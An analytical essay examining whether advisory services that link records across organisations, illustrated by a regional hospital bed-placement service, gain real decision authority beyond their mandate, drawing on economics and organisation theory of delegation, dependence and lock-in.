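# Do systems that join up data gain authority they were not given?

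## What the claim says, and what would show it true or false

A coordinating system is a computer service that links records which organisations doing related work usually keep apart. It lets people search and analyse those records together, and it advises the organisations on how to act together. It can give advice that no single organisation could have worked out alone. The claim is that such a system tends to end up deciding matters on which it was only allowed to advise. On this account, the shift happens as people come to depend on the system, without anyone having to grab power.

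Suppose twenty hospitals in one region sign up to a service that links their bed, operating-theatre and staffing records and recommends where patients should go. The contract allows the service only to advise. When a patient with a broken hip arrives at two in the morning and the local theatre is full until noon, the service recommends a hospital thirty kilometres away that has a staffed bed and a theatre free at eight. Before the service existed, the duty manager would have telephoned two or three neighbouring hospitals and sent the patient to the first that agreed. In the first year, managers check most recommendations by phone and turn down a fair number. Six years later the contract is unchanged, but managers rarely check. Finance departments base their budgets on the service's forecasts of patient numbers, and one hospital has closed a ward because the recommendations no longer brought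 in enough patients to fill it.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In the paper's model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate but holds back when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. In the example, the duty manager has formal authority because she may refuse any recommendation. The service has real authority to the extent that its recommendation determines where the patient goes, whatever she would have chosen herself.

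The claim could be true even if everyone acts sensibly, so it need not be a criticism. Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed superior approves the proposal because choosing for herself would risk something worse, and the duty manager may be right to do the same.

The mandate is what someone has expressly authorised the service to do, in this case to advise on the placement of patients. This definition excludes custom, which Aghion and Tirole list beside contracts, charters and the law as something that can give a person the right to decide. If custom counted, six years of accepting the service's advice without checking it might amount to a grant of authority. Authority gained in this way would then count as given, which would make the claim false by definition.

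The operator is the company or public body that runs the service, and is easily confused with the service itself. The operator chooses how much weight to give travel distance or cost when the service recommends which ward to close, and the software has no stake in the result. The operator may also hand judgement to an AI system whose limits an outside vendor has already set, which Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls "stacked delegation". The vendor trains the model, the operator writes the prompts and workflows, and users ask questions, but neither the operator nor its users can loosen the limits set in training. "The service decides" may therefore mean that the operator decides or that the vendor does. The practical way to find out is to ask who could change the recommendations.

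A field is a set of organisations that do related work and adjust to one another. Wooten and Hoffman (2016), in *Organizational Fields*, quote the sociologist Richard Scott, who defines its members as sharing a common meaning system and interacting "more frequently and fatefully" with one another than with outsiders. The twenty hospitals form a field, and a broader definition could also include their suppliers and regulators. A hospital's dependence is how much it would lose without the service. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, says dependence rises with how much a party cares about a goal and falls with the availability of other ways to reach it, allowing for what the party would have to give up to use them.

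### Four steps

The claim is really a chain:

1. Linking the records makes the service more useful.
2. Its usefulness makes the hospitals dependent on it.
3. Their dependence gives it real authority.
4. That authority grows, and nobody takes it back.

Writing about catastrophic risk from AI, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in this kind of argument does not automatically support the whole pathway. If each of the four steps held in four cases out of five, given the steps before it, the whole chain would hold in only about two cases out of five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

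Usefulness is the easiest step to check. One would compare patients' waiting times when hospitals follow recommendations from the linked records with their waiting times when each hospital uses its own records and a telephone. The reduction in waiting should also keep growing as more hospitals join. The step fails, or holds only weakly, if three neighbours' records supply nearly all of that reduction, or if hospitals define a "free bed" so differently that linking the records misleads everyone.

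The dependence step is harder to test because part of it is true by definition. Suppose the average wait was ten hours before the service and is seven hours with it. If the wait returns to ten hours during an outage, the hospitals have lost only the benefit of the service, as they would with anything useful and irreplaceable. If it rises to twelve, they have also lost something they had before the service, presumably the skill to do the task without it. The step adds something beyond the definition only if outages do more harm as the years pass, or if the alternatives disappear. A telephone desk that still works in year six would count against it, and so would a rival service that a hospital could adopt in a few weeks.

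Dependence on a service does not by itself give that service authority over decisions. Emerson equates one party's power with the other's dependence, but he means potential power, the amount of resistance that party could overcome, which shows only when it makes a demand the other would rather refuse. Hospitals depend on their electricity supply at least as much as on any advisory service, yet the electricity company does not choose who has surgery. An advisory service differs because it supplies the content of the decision. Park argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) contains a matching test for the person who signs: her approval is substantive only if she can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks and genuinely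 override the recommendation.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the service has authority, because managers who accept 97 recommendations in 100 might have made the same 97 choices without it. Disagreements are more informative. To find them, a hospital could have managers write down their own choice before they see the recommendation, and then count whose choice prevails when the two differ. Changes by the operator could also provide evidence. If the operator lowers the weight on travel distance and patients start going elsewhere, although no hospital decided that they should, the service or its operator had real authority over where patients go. If managers still overrule the service whenever they have a reason, even as outages become more disruptive, that would show that the hospitals depend on the service but are not under its authority.

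The last step is the most doubtful of the four, and it directly conflicts with a prediction of Emerson's theory. He holds that unequal relations are unstable because using an advantage sets off attempts to reduce it, and he derives four ways of doing so. In the example, the hospitals could place less value on perfect placement, keep a second source of advice, give the operator something it wants from them, such as standing, or band together so that the operator has no other customers to turn to. If such moves are common and succeed, authority will rise and then fall back. Emerson also describes an adjustment that leaves the inequality in place. The weaker party changes its values until compliance stops hurting, as when a manager comes to define good planning as following the forecast.

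The absence of any attempt to take authority back is weak evidence for "not taken back", since contented hospitals would not try. A better sign is a hospital that wants to leave but stays because leaving would cost too much, which is called lock-in. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system and still find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether the delegation remains reversible in practice. A hospital that withdrew for six months at tolerable cost would show that its own delegation was reversible, and several such hospitals would refute the step.

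### A forecast, a satnav and a regulator

These definitions should give sensible results in familiar cases, such as a weather forecast that everyone uses. The National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for NWS Core Partners* (2023) describes the Service's mandate, put into law by a 2017 Act of Congress, to provide information and interpretation that enable its partners to make their own decisions. Those partners include the officials who order evacuations. They depend on the forecast almost totally, because no county can run its own hurricane models. But the forecast covers wind and water, and the officials still have to weigh the disruption of emptying a town against the risk of leaving people in it. The Service has limited real authority even though officials depend on it heavily, so the third step cannot be automatic.

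The weather example is imperfect. The agency wants its forecasts to produce life-saving action, and the National Weather Service itself describes the service as "forecast advice". If a county made a rule to evacuate at a certain predicted flood level, the forecast would determine whether it evacuated, though the county would have chosen the rule and could change it. A more important difference from the hospitals is that a forecast doesn't affect the storm, while recommendations about patients affect which beds are free for later recommendations and, after some years, which wards exist.

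A driver using a satnav chooses the destination and lets the device choose the turns. This gives the device real authority over a small matter, for one trip, and the driver can take it back at any junction. But the device can also affect people who aren't using it. If routing software sends thousands of cars down one village lane, it makes a traffic decision that belonged to the local council, without the council's permission. The hospital service may similarly gain authority over ambulance crews and patients who never agreed to it.

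An aid can also affect its users after it is switched off. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a repeated coordination task. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to trade concessions with each other, and the effect persisted after the assistance was removed. This evidence concerns lost habits of cooperation, so it bears more on dependence than on authority.

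A regulator with a legal mandate has plenty of both kinds of authority, but the claim doesn't cover it because a legislature gave it that authority. The claim would apply only if the regulator came to decide things beyond its statute, for instance if hospitals began to treat its optional guidance on ward layout as an order.

### Neighbouring ideas

The process differs from a seizure of power, in which the operator would act against the hospitals' wishes, for instance by locking managers out of the transfer system or falsifying bed counts to steer patients. In the example, a manager still approves every transfer. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society through many small steps of AI adoption and without a takeover, is a related idea on a far larger scale. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it requires much more than delegation, since people who delegate may keep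 effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

Expressly delegated authority also falls outside the claim. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, describes a form of delegation that gives a system authority over the distribution and timing of activities across several actors, and ranks it as the highest degree of influence. If the twenty hospitals had voted to let the service assign patients directly, it would have more power than it does in the example, but the hospitals would have been entitled to give it all of that power.

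Real cases will often fall in between. Yasseri and colleagues imagine an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The system gains influence even though its technical abilities don't change. A hospital that adopted such a rule would grant some authority, but only within that hospital. Twenty such rules could together give the service control over patients across the whole region, though none of the rules mentions regional control.

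People most often confuse this process with function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the original ones. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) found the term in hundreds of publications a year but no paper on the concept itself. He defines it more narrowly, as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. If the operator began using the staffing records to rank nurses, that would be function creep, but it need not change who decides where patients go. Conversely, the service could gain complete control over placement while using the data only for placement. Both processes occur when finance departments start to budget from the forecasts, which is a new use and also extends the service's reach.

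An essay from the AI Now Institute calls function creep the normal way algorithmic systems operate, rather than an exception. Even if that is right, growth in uses need not last. Aaen and Nielsen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, followed a large Danish health-data project from 2003 to 2015. High expectations brought a surge of new features and stakeholders, which ended in the project's collapse.

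### "Voluntary" and "tends to"

The process is voluntary only in the sense that each hospital agrees to its own step, probably for good reasons. One closes its telephone desk to save two salaries, another shares its staffing records to get better recommendations, and a third starts basing its budget on the forecasts. Nobody decides on the combined effect of these steps.

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. If a hundred consumers each make a small choice, and the market combines those choices into one large outcome, the same consumers would not necessarily have voted for that outcome. Kahn also observed that a business bases its decisions on the likely combined effects of many customers' actions, while each customer considers only a single purchase. The operator of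 the hospital service is in the same position as the business.

Kahn's point does not show that the hospitals would have voted no. If someone had asked them at the start whether a shared service should in effect determine which wards stay open, most might have agreed. Their small consents are not evidence of how they would have voted. Those consents may also become less free as more hospitals join. Once nineteen hospitals place patients through the service, the twentieth has few neighbours it can still telephone to place its own.

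Finally, the claim is that such systems *tend* to gain authority, not that they always do. One advisory service that stayed advisory for thirty years would refute "always" but not "tend to". However, no evidence could refute a tendency stated too loosely, so to be testable, the claim has to be about proportions. It would be true if, among advisory systems that link records across organisations and stay in use for some years, clearly more gain real authority beyond their mandate than keep to it or lose authority. It would be false if the numbers were about even, or if most of the gains had been expressly granted. The count would also have to include systems that have closed, such as the Danish project, because a survey of services still running would miss those that closed because they grew.

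## Economic theory on why linked data makes a system hard to leave

Economists have studied the first two steps of the chain, how linked records become useful and how that usefulness leads to dependence, mainly in search engines, software and payment networks. Their models give good reasons why a single customer stays with a product that improves as it collects data, but weaker reasons why a whole group of customers should be unable to leave. That difference matters a great deal for the twenty hospitals.

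### Learning across users and within one user

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a cycle in which a firm uses its customers' data to improve its product, and the better product attracts more customers or more use, which produces more data. They call this data-enabled learning and divide it into two kinds. Across-user learning improves the product for everybody, as when data from each driver's journey improves the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Within-user learning improves it only for the person who supplied the data, as when a Nest thermostat learns one household's habits.

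The hospital service would do both. If one hospital's records show that patients over eighty with broken hips stay nine days rather than six, the service can forecast bed use better at every hospital. Data on how long one hospital's cleaners take to prepare a bed would mostly improve planning at that hospital.

Customers as a group can become trapped only when across-user and within-user learning are combined. With only across-user learning, a customer can try a rival next month and come back without losing anything, so she needn't guess what other customers will do. With only within-user learning, she loses more by leaving the longer she stays, because a rival would have to learn her habits afresh, but other people's choices make no difference to her. When a product learns in both ways, she loses something each time she switches, so she wants to settle on the product she expects everyone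 else to choose, because it will improve most. Hagiu and Wright show that this happens even if both competing products are free.

Their result has a simple form when two firms start with no data. Suppose customers expect one another to choose firm I. Its rival, E, is then certain to win only if its product, before any learning, is better by at least

δ × min(A, W)

where A is the gain from learning across all users, W is the gain from learning about one user (averaged over time), and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that customers put on the next period compared with this one. Say A is worth three hours off the average wait, W is worth one hour and δ is 0.9. The rival must then be better by 0.9 hours. If W were zero, any advantage at all would be enough, however large the pool of data behind A. A big shared pool therefore doesn't entrench a service by itself.

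Without such a coordination problem, the winning firm in the model is the one that creates the most value for users, including value from what it will learn later. So some of the dependence that worries people may result from customers choosing the better product.

### One hospital's nineteen partners

The hospitals also have a reason to stay together that is unrelated to learning. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021), a shorter article for policymakers, separates the effects of data from ordinary network effects, which arise because users want to deal with one another directly. Hospitals that transfer patients are such users, and the service can recommend only beds that it has data on.

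A patient might move between any two of the twenty member hospitals, which makes 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs. If one hospital leaves by itself, it loses all nineteen of its pairs, and each of the others loses one. If all twenty moved to a rival service on the same day, they would keep all 190.

Let each partner be worth one unit a year to a hospital on the present service, and 1.1 units on a rival that is ten per cent better. What a hospital gets then depends on how many others have already gone:

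| Other hospitals already on the rival | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 19 | 0 | 20.9 |

Every hospital would be better off if they all moved to the rival, at 20.9 units against 19. But a hospital gains by moving only after ten others have moved, and each of those ten would be worse off when it moved. This is a coordination problem. Both "all stay" and "all move" are stable, and the outcome depends on what the hospitals expect of each other, so the present service can survive even if none of them likes it.

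Twenty hospitals could coordinate a move more easily than twenty million shoppers, however, because their chief executives could meet in one room and sign an agreement to switch on a given date. Some pairs of hospitals also transfer more patients between them than others. If four neighbouring hospitals send most of their transfers to one another, those four could leave together and lose little. Dispersed users ignore how their own data affects everyone else, so Cong, an economist at Cornell, analyses a "user union" that represents and coordinates the users of a data platform.

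*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) finds a similar effect among employees. When each worker owns and can sell the data about how she works, one worker's sale strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the rest, and all of them may end up worse off. Collective ownership removes the problem in their model. By the same logic, a hospital that hands over its staffing records improves the service for all twenty hospitals, which makes the service a little harder for the others to do without.

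The hospitals in this example depend mostly on each other. They need a shared service, but they need this particular operator only until they can agree to replace it.

### Switching costs and early luck

A switching cost is what a customer must spend or give up to change supplier. For a hospital, it would include building new software connections, retraining staff, rebuilding budgets on different forecasts, and restoring any skill at placing patients by telephone that managers have lost. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that when products are incompatible, switching costs and network effects tie customers to sellers, which gives the sellers market power later. Sellers anticipate this power and compete for it with introductory offers. An operator might therefore give hospitals a free first year to gain a strong position in year six.

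If changing service costs a hospital €400,000 once, and the hospital plans five years ahead, the operator can charge it up to €80,000 a year more than an equally good rival (ignoring interest) before the hospital would save money by leaving. This gives the operator power over the price, but the hospital could still turn down every recommendation it disliked.

The service the hospitals end up with may depend a lot on luck. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Small chance events can determine which one wins, and the winner need not be the most efficient. Railway gauges are a standard example, because a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbours use it. In the hospitals' region, one service might win just because three hospitals happened to renew their computer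 contracts in the same spring.

Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not shift a locked-in market. In the table, a subsidy worth two units a year would not move any hospital, because the first to leave would need nineteen.

### What the centre can see and cut off

A service in the middle of a network has further advantages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that connecting *n* units through a central hub takes only *n* links, while connecting them all directly takes *n*(*n* − 1), counting each direction separately. For the 20 hospitals, that is 20 links instead of 380. The hub also has more leverage than any one manager, because it can withhold access to the whole network and she can withhold only what she controls.

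Political scientists have described how governments use such positions. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, examine the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. A state with authority over a central point in such a network can gather information from the traffic passing through it, or deny an adversary access, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, widens the definition to any actor that exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

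An operator fits Drezner's definition well enough, because it sees every hospital's shortages, while each hospital sees only its own shortages and the advice it receives. A threat to disconnect a hospital would be a seizure of power, which lies outside the claim. But the claim does cover the informational advantage, because the operator acquires it in the normal course of business. In Farrell and Newman's cases, the power belongs to a government with jurisdiction over the hub. Similarly, a health ministry might have more control over the hospital service than the company that runs it.

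### Hayek's objection and the reply from AI

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against centralising decisions. In 1945 he wrote that the data for a whole society are never "given" to a single mind. Much of what matters is knowledge of a particular time and place, which the people who have it often cannot put into a report. For example, a hospital's duty manager may know that the operating theatre listed as free at eight depends on an anaesthetist who has been up all night. If so, the decision about whether to use the theatre should stay with the duty manager.

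Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens this argument in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of that data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. The managers put in effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes, and they try harder when they own something that would still be valuable to them if they left.

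Two quantities decide the matter. One, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort gains value when headquarters directs both sites together. The other, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value of her effort that she could realise on her own. Once the terms common to both arrangements cancel, her incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the sites and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. The first is larger when

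λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive under central ownership, so this condition is enough for centralisation to produce more in total. Coordination would have to multiply the value of a manager's effort by more than 1.6 if she could realise a fifth of the value alone, and by more than 4 if she could realise all of it.

The same model represents Hayek's case by assuming that managers cannot pass on their local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the sites, and its ownership makes managers less motivated, so local ownership always does better. If AI records that knowledge, the condition above applies again. The threshold also depends on how much headquarters can process. With twenty sites and α at a fifth, λ must be above about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all twenty at once, and almost 4.9 if it can handle only five. Reading twenty hospitals' bed lists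 together is no longer difficult, so the processing limit has more or less gone in this example.

The knowledge limit has not disappeared to the same extent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, though they expect that advantage to shrink as AI improves. People also choose what to record, and it is less clear that better AI will solve this problem. Research reported by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard found that workers know a good deal that no manual contains, and believe they have substantial control over how much of it their employers see. Similarly, a hospital that suspects the service will recommend closing one of its wards has good reason to be vague about its spare beds.

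Knowledge can also move from the centre to the sites. Goldfarb observes in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that headquarters has know-how of its own, for instance in marketing or supply chains, and that AI could give this to a local restaurant owner who wants to forecast demand without a head office. With a capable AI model, a duty manager could likewise work out a good transfer herself, but she would still need a live list of the region's beds. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how may move this way, but hold that the centre keeps its advantage wherever the sites' decisions depend strongly on one another.

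Their argument supports the usefulness step well, but it gives much less support to the idea of authority that nobody granted. In the model, the parties choose together at the outset who will own what. Hospitals that behaved this way would see that central control benefited them and would vote for it, which would formally grant the authority. In the historical examples, too, the head offices already had the right to decide. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to give out free samples, and its co-founder said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart moved decisions about stock from its stores to its head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the four largest American retailers' share of their sector, which rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but that measures how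 big firms have become, and independent hospitals taking advice from an outsider are in a different position.

### How much more data is worth

A common objection is that extra data soon stops helping. If so, a rival could match the service with a modest amount of data, and dependence on the service would level off early.

Recent estimates mostly support this. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues used internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how results improve as queries accumulate. They predict that access to Google's much larger store of data would raise the share of Bing's results that users click on from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their work speculative. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) reports that the performance of language models rises in proportion to the size of the dataset raised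 to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the data. It is unclear whether the pattern extends to specialised data such as hospital records. In computer vision, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds diminishing returns in most set-ups even when data, computing power and model size all grow together, though the diminishing sets in more slowly for harder tasks.

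These figures concern more data of the same kind. Linking records from separate organisations can also add new kinds of data, and the closest evidence on the effect of this comes from health care. In *Economies of scope in data aggregation*, Carballa-Smichowski, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2023) kept the number of people in a pool of Dutch health data fixed and added more variables per person. One per cent more variables made predictions of health outcomes 0.087% to 0.132% more accurate. At that rate, doubling the variables would improve accuracy by roughly 6% to 10%. Returns increased until about three quarters of the variables were included, then diminished. Adding theatre schedules to bed counts may therefore keep improving predictions for some time after more bed counts have stopped helping.

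So the objection is strong against the idea that learning creates dependence. Hagiu and Wright mention hospitals among the large customers from which a newcomer could obtain most of the data it needs. The objection is weaker against dependence that comes from the connection to the nineteen partners. A rival can buy ten years of old transfer records, but only the hospitals can tell it which beds are free tonight. A hospital that leaves can no longer see its partners' free beds, however well the rival's software has learned. Still, each additional partner tends to add less value, since a twentieth hospital three hours' drive away adds little to what the nearest five provide.

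### Joining two services, or leaving with the data

The hospitals might also avoid the problem by belonging to two services at once. Hagiu and Wright exclude this possibility by assuming that each customer uses one product at a time. Goldfarb expects competition among several AI models to limit any one developer's power. If every hospital sent its bed counts to both services, any of them could immediately switch to following the other service's advice without losing any partners.

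Hospitals can easily share information with two services, but letting both allocate beds is harder, since each might promise the last bed in a ward to a different patient. The hospitals would need one shared register of reservations, and whoever ran it would hold the position that the hospitals were trying to keep anyone from holding.

The option to use several services may also go unused. People can switch search engines in seconds, yet 96% of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were using Google for most of their searches when it began. When the experimenters required Google users to choose an engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. But of those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept using it afterwards, when they were free to switch back. The estimated cost of switching was negligible. About a third of users were inattentive, and many had never learned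 what Bing was like. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed only $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Nearly everyone can therefore use a service while depending on it very little, so a count of how many hospitals use the service would be poor evidence for the second step.

Portable data and open standards more directly reduce what a hospital loses by leaving a service. Portability lets it take its own history to a rival, so it loses less within-user learning. To keep seeing its neighbours' free beds, though, it needs the two services to exchange live information in a common format. It can then change service by itself and keep its nineteen partners. Farrell and Klemperer's account of lock-in assumes incompatible products, so much of it no longer applies once a working standard exists. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list portability and interoperability rules among the forces that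 could keep control dispersed.

How hard a system is to leave also depends on the type of access it gives its members. Carballa-Smichowski, Lefouili and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing or analytics sharing?*, distinguish platforms that let members use the pooled data from those that give them only the results of the analysis. A hospital that has received only recommendations for six years has little to take with it if it leaves. Any large scheme, including the NHS data platform in England, has to settle in its contracts which type of access members get.

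Forcing the incumbent to hand its data to competitors is a less reliable remedy. Hagiu and Wright show that a rival that expects to receive the data has less reason to win customers early with low prices, so customers can lose overall. Allcott and colleagues find that sharing Google's search data would barely change market shares.

### When the two steps hold

Linking records makes a service more useful when a decision at one site changes what is possible at another and the records contain different information. People at each site must also be able to record what they know and have no strong reason to hide it. Emergency transfers in a crowded region meet these conditions fairly well, at least until the service starts to affect which wards stay open.

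A useful service makes its members dependent on it only if they get much of its value from live dealings with one another, cannot reach each other through a rival, find it too costly to run two services side by side, and have no practical way of moving together. In a region with a common standard for bed data, hospitals could reach each other through a rival, so they could change service one at a time. A region whose twenty contracts expired on the same day, under a single purchasing board, could credibly threaten to leave as a group. But if the contracts end in different years and bed counts travel only in the operator's own format, each hospital is stuck, even if the service has never learned anything from its data.

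## Organisation theory on how the better-informed party comes to decide

Dependence alone does not give the service real authority. To explain where that authority comes from, economists look at who knows more about the options, and sociologists look at who would be hard to replace.

### Why a manager approves what she has not checked

Aghion and Tirole model a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals. In the hospital example, the duty manager is the principal and the service is the agent. Software has no interests of its own, so the agent's interests are those of the service's operator. The model's projects are the hospitals where tonight's patient could go. At first neither party can tell them apart, and at least one would be bad enough that neither party would pick at random.

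The principal finds out what every project is worth with probability E. She sets E herself by deciding how much effort to put into checking, and the effort costs her g(E). The agent finds out with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, so α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how closely their interests agree. If she knows the answer, she picks her own favourite whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows, she approves the proposal, because it is worth something to her and her alternatives are to guess or do nothing. Her expected payoff is

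EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases where the agent has real authority, which are a share (1 − E)e of all decisions. The principal does best by checking until the added burden of a little more checking equals the added benefit, which happens when g′(E) = (1 − αe)B. She therefore checks less when the agent is better informed or when their interests are closer.

If B is 1, g(E) is E²/2 and the technology fixes e, her best choice is E = 1 − αe. The table follows a manager whose service improves and then becomes less aligned with her interests.

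| | Weak service | Strong service | Strong, interests drift, she does not notice | Strong, interests drift, she notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e (service knows the answer) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| α (agreement of interests) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| E (manager knows the answer) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Service's proposal prevails | 20% | 65% | 65% | 24% |
| Her payoff | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

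When the service improves, the manager knows the answer in 28% of cases instead of 60%, and the service's proposal prevails in 65% of cases instead of 20%. She gives up control because her payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.76.

The same arithmetic suggests why the contract in the example still says "advise" after six years. If the manager gave the operator the formal right to decide, her payoff with the strong service would be 0.725, a little less than the 0.76 she gets by keeping the right and seldom using it. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving such a right away is that an agent whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects. If the quality of the software is fixed, that reason disappears. The manager then always does at least as well by keeping the formal right, however much real authority she loses. (In laboratory tests of the model, people tend to keep the right even when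 giving it up would pay.)

A hospital's board might want the manager to keep more control than she would choose to. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarises a model in which a firm may refuse to delegate decisions to an AI that performs better than its staff, because delegating would lead staff to put less effort into their own judgement. A board with the same concern could require managers to work out some placements unaided, even if those placements were slightly worse.

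### When the interests drift apart

Suppose α falls from 0.8 to 0.3, perhaps because the operator has begun to favour hospitals that buy its other products. If the manager goes on checking as little as before, her payoff is 0.44. Without the service she would have checked everything herself and got 0.50, so she is now worse off for using it. At that level of checking, she would break even at an α of 0.4. But if she notices the change, she checks much more and gets 0.54, so even a badly biased adviser is worth having if she knows how biased it is.

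Much therefore depends on whether she would notice the drift. In a special case of the model, only two projects are serious, one worth B to her and the other worth nothing, and α is the probability that both parties prefer the same one. With the strong service and an α of 0.8, she overrules the service in 5% of all decisions before the drift and would overrule it in about 18% afterwards. A hospital that kept a tally would almost certainly notice the increase, unless she was checking proposals against the service's own figures.

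The earlier shift of control is much harder to detect. When the service is strong rather than weak, the share of decisions in which it gets its way even though she would have chosen differently with full information rises from 4% to 13%. The share in which she overrules it only falls from 6% to 5%, so someone counting overrulings would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

These figures depend on the simple cost function. Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost of checking rises without limit as the principal approaches certainty, so she never knows everything. With E²/2, the manager can reach complete certainty at a finite cost, so she looks better off without a service than she would under their assumption. A steeper curve would change the 0.50 and the break-even point, but she would still check less as the service improved.

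Fixing e is a simplification too. In the full model the agent chooses how hard to work, and works harder when the principal interferes less, because the agent's preferred option is then more likely to be adopted. Software runs the same whether or not a manager is checking, so a fixed e is reasonable over a month. Over several years the operator may well invest more in a service whose advice people follow, which would give managers another reason to check less. The model also leaves out any loss of skill, since checking never gets harder for a manager who is out of practice.

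The model also implies that better software can give an operator that cares where patients go a reason to share its recommendations but withhold the data behind them. An agent gains from helping the principal to inform herself only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of the agent's best outcome that the agent gets when the principal chooses. If β is 0.8, the operator of the weak service, with an e of 0.5, would want managers to see the bed counts behind its advice. The operator of the strong service, with an e of 0.9, would rather they did not, because its own choice is so likely to prevail if they stay uninformed. An operator that cares only about renewing its contract might still publish everything to keep its customers happy.

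### Overload, urgency and twenty superiors

Several other conditions give an agent real authority in the model, and most are common in hospitals. One is overload. Suppose the duty manager handles transfers, staffing, theatre lists and discharges, each with its own advisory service as good as the strong one above, and the burden of checking depends on the total amount she does across all four. She then knows the answer in only 7% of cases of each kind, instead of 28%, and the services' proposals prevail in 84%.

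Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm is always best off with its managers somewhat overloaded. A manager with too much to do can credibly promise not to meddle, which encourages her subordinates to show initiative. Nobody would believe that promise from a manager with time to spare. If software needs no such encouragement, an overloaded hospital loses control without gaining this benefit.

Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, checking delays the project. The sooner the project becomes obsolete, the less checking is worthwhile, and if α is high enough she approves at once. A free bed in a crowded region may be gone in twenty minutes, so a manager at two in the morning has good reason to accept the recommendation. Urgency can't explain why a hospital would follow the service's forecasts when deciding whether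 to close a ward, because that decision takes months.

For those slower decisions, having many superiors probably matters more. The weight the service gives to travel distance affects all twenty hospitals, so if one of them pays for an audit of it, all twenty benefit. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners share the return from a project, each has less reason to investigate it. With the strong service and the same cost function, a single owner would find out the truth with probability 0.28. Twenty equal owners would each do so little that the chance of at least one finding out would be about 0.20. This result can reverse if the cost of checking rises very steeply with effort, because twenty owners each doing a little are then more effective than one doing a lot.

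The hospitals may also disagree about the weight. A teaching hospital might want complex cases from the whole region, while a small hospital wants enough routine surgery to keep its ward open. If any change needs unanimous agreement, the operator's existing setting will probably stay in place, and a skilful operator could play one hospital against another. But disagreement can also help the hospitals. Aghion and Tirole point out that superiors with conflicting interests may investigate for themselves instead of trusting one another's recommendations.

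An agent also gains more real authority when its results are measured well, and the principal may have little reason to regret this. At General Electric in the 1980s, the head office paid little attention to the mature businesses, which it ran through strict budgets and bonuses, but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where financial incentives were harder to design. Hospitals that tied the operator's fee to average waiting times would similarly need to check individual placements less, provided that waiting time was nearly all they cared about.

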